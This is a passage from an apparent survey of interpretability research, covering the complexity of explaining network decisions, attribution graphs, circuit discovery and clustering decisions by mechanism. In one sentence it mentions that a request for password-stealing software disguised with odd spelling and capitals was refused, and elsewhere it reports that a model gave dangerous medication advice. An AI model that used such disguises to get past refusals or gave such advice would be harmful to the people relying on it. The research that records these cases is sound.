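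Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite assumption to Hendrycks and Hiscott. They hypothesise that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. This has some support, because trained networks often work on inputs that were not in their training data, which would be impossible if their behaviour followed no pattern. But people may not be able to understand that pattern.

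Even a system with no short overall description can have short reasons for each decision. For example, a decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on the path to each answer can have more than a million endpoints. If its questions and answers followed no overall scheme, no summary would be much shorter than the tree. Yet the answers to at most 20 questions are enough to explain any one decision. The contrast between features and decisions would be sharpest in a system like this, because researchers could explain every decision they looked at and still have no compact list.

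Doubling the number of endpoints in the tree adds only one question to each explanation. The tree is therefore also a counterexample to a more general sceptical position, described in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until they are useless. At the other extreme, if a coin toss determined the output of a function of 100 variables for each input, a sufficient reason for a typical decision would have to include well over 90 of the variables. Where language models fall between these extremes is an empirical question, and we can't infer the answer from the size of their weights.

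Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather look for general rules at a higher level, in patterns of activity across many neurons. This approach is compatible with listing kinds of decisions, as long as the list doesn't have to account for every neuron.

### How hard it is to find a reason

A short reason is only useful if someone can find it. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In a polynomial-time method, the number of steps grows like $n^2$ or $n^3$ rather than $2^n$. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. For problems in coNP, it can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and most theorists believe that no polynomial-time method solves them.

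Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees (in a slightly generalised form), perceptrons and multilayer neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. For each type of model, they asked how hard it is to determine whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ variables.

It is easy to find a shortest reason for a perceptron's decision. Each variable contributes a fixed amount to the total, so a program can rank the variables by their contributions and check whether the top $k$ are enough. The majority vote is a perceptron, and although it has a huge number of equally short reasons, finding one is easy because any 51 yes votes will do. In a decision tree, the questions on the path to the answer already give a reason, but a smaller one may exist, and finding the smallest is NP-complete.

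In a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete, since any of exponentially many settings of the other variables might change the output. Finding the smallest reason is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which theorists believe is harder than NP. The added difficulty comes from having to determine whether a small set of variables *exists* such that *every* setting of the others leaves the output unchanged.

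Barceló and colleagues also studied the problem of finding the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision, which is a formal version of asking what would have had to be different. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for trees and perceptrons but is NP-complete for neural networks.

### One input or all of them

These results concern reasons for one decision at a time. Bassan and colleagues compared them with global sufficient reasons, which are sets of variables that settle the output on every input. The difficulty of finding the smallest set depends on the type of model:

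| Type of model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Perceptrons | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | coNP-complete |

For perceptrons, the global question is harder than the local one because a variable's importance depends on how the other weights add up. Suppose the weights are 3, 3 and 1. If the threshold is 3, the last variable never affects the output. If the threshold is 4, it can, because 3 falls short of the threshold and 3 + 1 reaches it. With many weights, finding out whether some combination of the others falls short by no more than the variable's own weight is a well-known hard problem.

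The global question is easier for trees and neural networks. Bassan and colleagues prove that a function has only one minimal global sufficient reason, so a program can find it by starting with all the variables and dropping each one that makes no difference. The order doesn't affect the result, as it can for a single decision. For example, when the logged-in user is both owner and administrator, dropping "owner" first leaves "logged in and administrator", and dropping "administrator" first leaves "logged in and owner". In a neural network, checking whether a variable makes a difference is still hard, but the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of variables, and tools for verifying networks can attempt them.

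A global sufficient reason identifies the variables that ever matter but omits the rule that combines them, so it does not show that a network's general behaviour is easier to explain than its individual decisions. The global reason for the file program is the set of all three variables. A stricter program that required the user to be logged in, an owner *and* an administrator would have the same global reason but would make different decisions.

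Mechanistic interpretability mostly studies the inside of a network, where the order of difficulty changes again. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for small circuits in multilayer networks, taking single neurons as the components. Finding a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the full network is NP-complete for one input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for all inputs.

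This reverses the order that Bassan and colleagues found for neural networks, but the two results are about different things. A program can check a circuit on one input just by running it, but to check a sufficient reason for one input, it has to consider every setting of the other variables. So the reason for a single decision includes a claim about many inputs, while a circuit for a single decision does not. A circuit found on the Dallas prompt could fail on the Oakland prompt without contradicting anything the researchers had established.

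Adolfi and colleagues found that the problem stays hard even when the network is made shallower, and that several kinds of approximate solution are also intractable in the worst case. Two more modest tasks take polynomial time. One is to find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable, even if others are superfluous. A program can do this by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one. The other is to find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another, which only requires running the network on the examples and reading the activations.

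### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results are about the worst case. They imply that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method works for every network, but an efficient method might still work for the networks people actually train. The proofs rely on networks that encode difficult logic problems. For example, Barceló and colleagues show how to build any logical circuit out of ReLU units. The unit

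$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0, so it computes AND. A method that could quickly explain every network could therefore quickly solve the logic problems too. Training on text may never produce networks like these.

NP-complete problems are also often manageable in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the search for a circuit on one input into a satisfiability problem, for which good solvers exist. They think trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they say the evidence so far is against this, since existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. Research continues on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, the subject of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

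A researcher can avoid some of the difficulty by accepting an estimate instead of a proof that a set of variables determines the output. A program can hold those variables fixed, try 10,000 random settings of the others, and estimate how often the output stays the same, usually to within one percentage point. That is good enough for many explanations, but it cannot rule out rare exceptions, so it cannot prove that a model *never* does something.

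An explanation that can be computed quickly isn't necessarily useful. A program can quickly find a smallest sufficient reason for a majority vote among 10,001 people, but that reason is a list of 5,001 names. "Most people voted yes" is a better explanation, but it doesn't meet the formal definition, which requires a list of particular voters.

These results also do not show that decisions are harder to explain than features, since finding a smallest sufficient reason for the firing of the "Texas" latent is the same kind of problem as finding one for the output "Austin". Labels only describe when a latent fires. Adolfi and colleagues found that the corresponding task for neurons is easy on a given set of examples, but they left open how hard it is when the answer has to hold for every possible input.

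## Explaining one decision by tracing it

Researchers still try to explain particular decisions in particular trained models, even though the worst cases are hard. The most prominent method is circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt that shows which active latents influenced which others and the output.

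### Building an attribution graph

Researchers start by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Its imitation of the MLP's output in layer $\ell$ is therefore

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, \mathbf{a}^{k}$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{k}$ lists how strongly the latents of layer $k$ fire and $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions they write into layer $\ell$.

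The transcoder can then replace the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer research model, using 10 million latents and prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token half of the time. Explaining a particular answer requires a substitute that actually gives that answer, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt:

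1. They run the original model on the prompt and record how much each attention head attends to each position. They also record the factors by which the model rescales its activations, a step known as normalisation. In the substitute, they freeze all these numbers.
2. At each layer and position, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. They call these corrections error nodes, and nobody can interpret them.

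On this prompt, the adjusted substitute has exactly the same activations and output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the adjusted substitute to an approximation of a curve around one point. For example, the line $6x - 9$ touches the curve $x^2$ at $x = 3$. At 3.1 they differ by only 0.01, but at 5 the line gives 21 and the curve gives 25.

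Freezing makes it easy to divide up influence, because the input to each latent becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a latent $s$ to a node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how strongly $s$ fires and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them. Suppose a "say Austin" latent receives $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ from a "Texas" latent, $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ from a "say a capital" latent and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 5.5, and it fires if that exceeds its threshold. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

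Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The researchers rescale the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, ignoring their signs. If $N$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \ldots$$

Pruning the graph to the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

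Two scores measure how much of a graph researchers can interpret. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens rather than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that leads all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node. After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors too. For one prompt, which asked the model to complete an acronym, stricter pruning had this effect:

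| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

On another example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Shorter paths probably explain most of the gap in replacement scores. If 80% of every node's input comes from interpretable sources, a two-step path preserves $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the influence and a four-step path preserves 41%. On a prompt about capitals, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

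The shorter paths may also leave out real steps. On that prompt ("Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:"), the ordinary transcoders showed a long chain of Copenhagen latents activating each other, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into latents in the first layer. They also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. If the model really goes through these steps, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the computation runs.

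### From Dallas to Austin

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues grouped latents with similar roles into supernodes, which they labelled by hand. The "Dallas" supernode activates the "Texas" supernode. The "capital" supernode activates "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin", which raises the score of "Austin". The shortcut operates alongside this route.

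These arrows describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them on Claude 3.5 Haiku. After choosing the groups and their labels, they pushed the activity of one group at a time below zero. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. The "Dallas" group therefore helps explain why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", and the "say a capital" group helps explain why it named a capital at all.

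A graph can also show that the model selected a word before writing it. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, where latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Changing these latents at the line break changed the last word, while changing them at any other token had no effect. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

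Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Broader tests by Ameisen and colleagues were encouraging but mixed. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent from the original model. When they made the same change to the substitute and original models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Tests on individual examples are also fairly easy to pass, because the researchers usually change a whole group of latents and report the layer at which the change has the largest effect.

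### What ties a graph to its prompt

Nearly everything in the graph for Dallas is specific to that prompt. The strengths $a_s$, the error nodes, and the attention patterns included in the weights $w_{s \to t}$ all come from one run of the model. Pruning removes whatever had little influence on this output. The part of $w_{s \to t}$ that does not pass through attention is the same for every prompt, apart from rescaling, so researchers can study it without running a prompt.

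The groups also depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt. On a prompt about digital cameras, their differences might matter a great deal. In a graph for a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" group included a latent that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". The label "Michael Jordan" correctly describes that latent's role in the graph but would be misleading in a dictionary.

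The same label can even refer to different latents in two graphs. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A group called "say 'during'" would therefore have to contain different latents on different prompts, which makes it hard to study how far a mechanism generalises.

When Lindsey and colleagues repeated the analysis with Oakland, the graph had the same shape, which suggests that the mechanism is general. But they had to trace the second prompt too to learn that the shape was the same.

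### Reasons missing from the graph

Freezing attention can remove the part of a decision that needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentioned visiting "Aunt Sally" and later broke off after the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In the graph, latents for "Sally" on the earlier token connect directly to the output, so the explanation is that the model said "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to that name, which followed the earlier "Aunt", rather than to some other word, because the method takes attention as given.

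On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three latents that seem to fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that these latents mattered.

Error nodes can also hide the reason for a decision. Someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal.

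Sometimes a model's decision depends on a latent that did *not* fire. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which other latents suppress when the model recognises a name or a question. To explain why the model made up an answer, researchers need to know what kept these latents from firing. A standard attribution graph contains only active latents, so researchers have to choose which of the tens of millions of inactive ones to examine.

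Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and including any latent active on either. The method depends on this contrast, and someone has to think of the second prompt, so it is less able to reveal causes that nobody suspected.

### Adding attention back

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tackled the attention problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head decides how much to attend from position $q$ to position $k$ by computing a score from the two activations:

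$$\text{score} = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{x}_k$$

If each activation is a sum of latents' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ at strengths $a_i$, multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of latents, plus terms for constants and errors:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{d}_j\right) + \ldots$$

Here latent $i$ is active at position $q$ and latent $j$ at position $k$. The researchers rank the terms by size and look at the largest. If 100 latents are active at each position, they have 10,000 pairs to rank for a single head at that pair of positions. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to know which heads to examine.

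For "Aunt Sally", this revealed two steps. At "Sally", heads that attend from a first name to the title before it attended to "Aunt", and latents for the name of an aunt or uncle became active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" because those latents were active there. When the researchers removed these latents from the second group of heads' inputs, the model predicted typical names for aunts instead.

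For the history question, attention heads attended to the option where "correct answer" latents were active. Suppressing these latents on B and adding them to A or C changed the model's choice. The graph did not make clear how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured that part.

When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes". One set of heads responds when the colour and the fruit fit together, and another responds when they clash. The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence that it did.

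To separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues used SAEs at every layer instead of a transcoder, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear and the results may be even more specific to the prompt. A head that attends more to one position also attends less to others, and the researchers still have to look by hand for latents that kept it from attending elsewhere.

### A circuit for a skill and a circuit for a query

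Tracing can work without a transcoder. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for circuits in the model itself, where the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. The paper distinguishes a capability circuit, which covers a skill across many prompts, from a query circuit, which covers the model's answer to a single prompt.

Researchers can score an edge by estimating how much the model's performance would change if the edge carried its value from an altered prompt. They average these scores over a dataset to find a capability circuit, but use a single query to find a query circuit. In both cases, they keep the highest-scoring edges.

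A comparison of capability circuits and query circuits used a standard task for GPT-2 Small. In one example, Amy and Laura get a snack, Laura gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Amy". With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the capability circuit recovered about 65% of performance on the dataset, while query circuits recovered less than 50% per query on average.

The scores from one query are noisy, so an edge can look important by chance. Averaging over many queries reduces this noise. A single answer can therefore be harder to explain than behavior across many queries, although the worst-case results of Adolfi and colleagues suggested the opposite. The scores also treat edges one at a time and ignore how they work together.

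Wu and Barez get around the problem by sampling. They have a language model write nine paraphrases of the query, build a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keep whichever best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{altered}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

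where $L$ measures how strongly the right answer is preferred by the full model, by the circuit, and by the full model on the altered query. If these values are 5, 3.4 and 1, the faithfulness is $1 - 1.6/4 = 0.6$.

They reached this level on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, circuits with 5,000 of its 386,713 edges (1.3%) had an average faithfulness of about 0.6. Without sampling, circuits needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same score. For a model with 8 billion parameters, circuits of 5,000 edges reached only 0.4 on one subject.

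Picking the best of ten circuits by testing them on the same query favours lucky matches. But luck can't account for most of the result, because the best of ten *random* circuits scored only about 0.2 at this size. For one query about names, seven circuits of 500 edges (one for the skill, one from the query and five from paraphrases) had 66 edges in common. This suggests that the circuits share a core, but that many of their other edges depend on the wording the researchers started from.

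The circuit also depends on how researchers alter the prompt, because the altered prompt sets the contrast. Wu and Barez replaced each exam question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and kept the options, so their circuits contain edges that connect the question to the options. An earlier benchmark changed the options' labels from letters to numbers, which mostly picks out edges for matching labels.

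These circuits cover one-token answers and come without labels. Wu and Barez read SAE latents from the nodes of one GPT-2 Small circuit, but had to inspect the result by hand.

### Labelling and scoring traces automatically

An experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one attribution graph, according to a report that Birardi and Paulo (2026) cite in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. At that rate, reading the graphs for a thousand prompts would take about a year of full-time work.

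Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the whole process in *ADAG*. They trace the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than latents, and compute two profiles for every neuron in the graphs. One profile records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely outputs. A program groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model describes each group. Another language model scores the description by simulation, as for latents, but predicts the profiles instead of firing strengths.

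The researchers first tested the language model's labels on eight groups that people had already identified in the circuit for the Dallas question. Its labels for what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for an expert's. Its labels for a group's effect on the output scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the expert's. The language model had an advantage because it made 20 attempts at each label and kept the best.

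The program then formed its own 64 groups from a set of questions about state capitals. Most groups made little difference to the Dallas answer when switched off, but a few mattered a lot, including two whose effects fit their labels. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model's top answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas". Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

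In a harder test, the prompt came from a hurried user who had five pills left over and couldn't remember which to take. The model sometimes gave dangerous advice, such as taking all five. Arora and colleagues traced 150 variants of this prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful answers to the original prompt from 28% to 88%, as the label would suggest.

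Another group, labeled "medication safety deflection", had more influence on prompt variants that produced fewer harmful answers, as the label suggests. But switching the group off reduced harmful answers to zero, whereas the label implies that they would increase.

Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to group latents. For each prompt, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts on the same concepts, and a program records where each latent fires on them. In the Dallas prompt, one latent in Gemma-2-2B peaks on "is". On the probes it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always where "capital" could come next. The rules therefore label it as promoting "capital", which the original prompt alone would not have shown.

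For the Dallas graph, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 latents in eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-labelled public graph scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it used only 21 latents, which probably explains much of the difference.

The more informative test swapped one state for another, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Texas and California. For each of the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing that state's groups and activating those for Texas. They succeeded for 40 states with automatic groups and 38 with hand-labelled groups for Texas. Random latents never worked, and the most influential latents worked for only 6 states.

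The success rate was 73% across all pairs of states. On similar two-step questions, it was 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. These rates are generous because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for the right strength. Random latents were given the same search, so the comparison with them is still fair. But changing the city, state and capital together was the best choice for only 15% of the pairs of states, so the labels alone did not determine which groups to change.

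It may also be possible to skip the graph. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to answer questions about the internals of another model or of a fixed copy of itself. The questions cover what activates a given direction, how the output would change if researchers replaced an activation, and how an answer would change without part of the prompt. The correct answers for training come from existing labels and from running the experiments.

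A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to explain itself scored 0.76 for agreement with the existing labels of latents it had not seen in training. Copying the label of the most similar training latent scored 0.59, and an explainer based on a different model of the same size scored 0.70. The researchers report that models had an advantage in explaining themselves on all three kinds of question.

The explainers could also describe whole activations, which belong to one point in one text and are not in any dictionary. Predictions from these descriptions had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real values, compared with 0.39 for copying the nearest label. The correlation was only about 0.33 for the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts, which is closer to what a question about a decision requires.

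### Traces and the four conditions

These methods come closer to meeting the scoring condition of enumeration than any other condition. ADAG can score every label by the same procedure, and Li and colleagues can check any prediction about a deleted hint by deleting the hint. Swap tests are less general because they need prompts with interchangeable parts. However, none of these methods scores a whole explanation. Eight labels for the Dallas graph could each score well even if together they leave out the shortcut. Completeness measures how much of a graph consists of interpretable parts, but wrong labels would not change it.

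Automatic methods can label each group separately, but the labels are less independent than those in a dictionary. Which neurons ADAG puts in a group depends on the other neurons and prompts in the analysis, and on the number of groups, which the researchers choose by hand. Adding more prompts could change the groups that need labels.

Coverage is poor even for a single decision. Birardi and Paulo's rules left 724 of the 1,182 latents in the Dallas graph ungrouped, and that graph was already built with attention frozen and inactive latents excluded. An explainer can correctly predict the effect of deleting a hint without identifying any mechanism.

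None of the methods has a fixed list of items before a new prompt arrives. An explainer can be trained in advance, but it can't describe anything until someone supplies an activation or a question. ADAG's groups might serve as a fixed list for later questions about capitals if new prompts use the same groups.

Without such a list, automation reduces the work needed for each explanation but not the number of explanations. Finding one query circuit with nine paraphrases took Wu and Barez an average of 132 seconds on a billion-parameter model. At that speed, tracing a million answers a day would take about 1,500 machines running around the clock, and each day's new answers would also have to be traced.

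## Grouping decisions by the mechanism behind them

Researchers can list decisions by mechanism only if the traces of different decisions fall into groups. The list would be much more useful if different researchers found the same groups.

### Early attempts

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues suggested that a model's abilities come in discrete units, which they called quanta. Their method for finding quanta, called quanta discovery, groups a model's next-token predictions by their gradients. A prediction's gradient has one number for each weight, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the loss on that prediction. If two gradients have a cosine similarity close to 1, the same adjustment to the weights would improve both predictions, which suggests that the predictions rely on the same parts of the model. For example, if the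 model has a single mechanism for counting, the method should group together predictions that continue a numbered list.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) connected this idea to dictionaries in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They took clusters of predictions that a program had found and looked for the circuit of SAE latents behind them.

Both methods start from predictions on ordinary text, so they can find kinds of decision that nobody thought to look for. But a shared gradient is indirect evidence of a shared mechanism. More recent studies compare circuits directly, using much narrower sets of prompts.

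### One task, different groups in different models

Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification, the two-name task that Wu and Barez used for GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". If a model had only one mechanism for this, the traces of all such prompts should look much the same.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They combined 15 wordings with two orders of the names and generated 100 prompts for each combination, for a total of 3,000. The recipient's name comes first in one order ("When Mary and John went…") and second in the other ("When John and Mary went…"). For every prompt that a model completed correctly, they traced which attention heads mattered and what information those heads received from earlier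 components.

Each trace is a set of connections, so two traces $A$ and $B$ can be compared by how many connections they share:

$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two traces have 150 connections each and share 100 of them, they have 200 different connections between them and the distance is 0.5. A program starts with every trace in its own group and keeps merging the two groups with the smallest average distance until one group is left. The merges form a tree. Someone then chooses a height at which to cut the tree into groups, and a lower cut gives more groups.

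The three models gave different results:

- GPT-2 Small split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names, with no clear subdivision by wording.
- Pythia-160M split into a larger number of small groups that matched the wordings, with little sign of the order of the names.
- Gemma-2-2B did not split cleanly by either. Prompts with the same order tended to be close together, but several groups cut across both order and wording.

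Franco and colleagues partly explained the split for GPT-2. One attention head in the tenth layer copies the right name to the output in both groups, but it receives very different signals in each. On "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. The mark can't identify the recipient when the recipient comes first, so on those prompts the head relies on broader cues about parallel or repeated structure.

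The head does the same job in both cases but for different reasons, so comparing which components were active would tend to miss the difference. The groups did separate least clearly when the researchers compared only components, more clearly when they compared connections, and most clearly when they also compared the direction in activation space that each connection used. Exact comparison can also exaggerate differences. For example, a head in one GPT-2 group received nearly the same signals as a head from a different layer in the other group.

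The explanation is tentative because it depends on labels that a language model wrote. In a test similar to fuzzing, 63% of the labels for GPT-2's signals did reliably better on relevant passages than on random ones, compared with 31% for Gemma's.

Some groups differ only slightly. Two of Pythia's groups correspond to people "working at" a place and people "commuting to" one. The second wording contains an extra "to", and Pythia uses one of its heads a second time to handle it. The two circuits are otherwise very similar. They could count as two kinds of decision, or as one kind with an optional step.

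The researchers ran 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model. The traces split first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language, although Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more than the others. Cutting this tree near the top gives two kinds, and cutting it lower gives about eight. On the same prompts, Gemma's traces grouped by language but not by name order.

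### A faithful circuit can hide two mechanisms

Most methods for finding circuits can't discover groups like these because they average over all the prompts and return one circuit per task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, CircuitLasso, which replaces experiments on the model with a regression on recorded activations, but it also returns a single circuit for the whole set of prompts.

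Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the prompts don't share a mechanism. They mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). The other was keeping track of objects in boxes. For example, a prompt might put a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name what box D contains. They measured faithfulness much as Wu and Barez did, with a score of 1 for a circuit that favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Here, though, scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits limited to 5% of the model's edges, the results were:

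| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. It largely combines parts of the two separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

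The two circuits could be combined because much of the addition circuit was unnecessary. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it performs equally well on addition.

A researcher who had grouped these prompts under one name, such as "short completion questions", would have found a single faithful circuit and had no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Similarly, a "blue square" latent can hide two separate features.

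### Variants of the same task

Addition and boxes are different tasks, so Rai and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens within a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of names, the position of the box in question, or whether a sum appeared in digits or words. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than random variation in the test prompts would explain. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants:

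| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total mostly reflects the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so the surface of a task can change without changing the mechanism.

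The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best candidates for separate mechanisms. Three come from replacing names with letters in the indirect-object task ("Person X and Person Y"), which had the same effect in all three models. Three others compare the last of eight boxes with an earlier one. In the remaining pair, one failure is small. A circuit from prompts with three names scored 0.91 on prompts with an extra clause, compared with 0.98 for those prompts' own circuit, a gap of about 6 points when random variation could explain 5.

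One-way transfer was by far the most common result, and it is harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the last of eight boxes scored 0.93 on questions about that box, while the circuit for the first box scored only 0.27 on the same questions. On first-box questions, the last-box circuit scored 1.22, higher than the first-box circuit's own 0.80. The last-box circuit might contain everything needed to answer first-box questions and more, or the two mechanisms might overlap. Either way, they would not be two cleanly separate entries in a list.

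The box positions also have no obvious boundary between them. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined edges, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 41% for the first and last positions. The circuits at the two ends clearly differ, but where to divide the eight positions into groups is the researcher's choice, much like where to divide the temperature curve that Bhalla and colleagues found into "cold" and "hot" latents.

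Differences between the edges of two circuits are weak evidence on their own that the model is using different mechanisms. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts shared only 58% of their combined edges, compared with 30% to 48% for the seven pairs with no transfer. Rai and colleagues also mention other work in which several circuits with little overlap supported the same task. So two prompts could produce different circuits even if the model handles them in the same way. Transfer is a better test because it measures what a circuit does.

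### Sorting prompts automatically

The researchers chose the variants by guessing where mechanisms might differ. To find groups without such guesses, Rai and colleagues recorded which edges mattered for each prompt, compressed each record to 20 numbers and ran a standard clustering program. They then found a separate circuit for each cluster.

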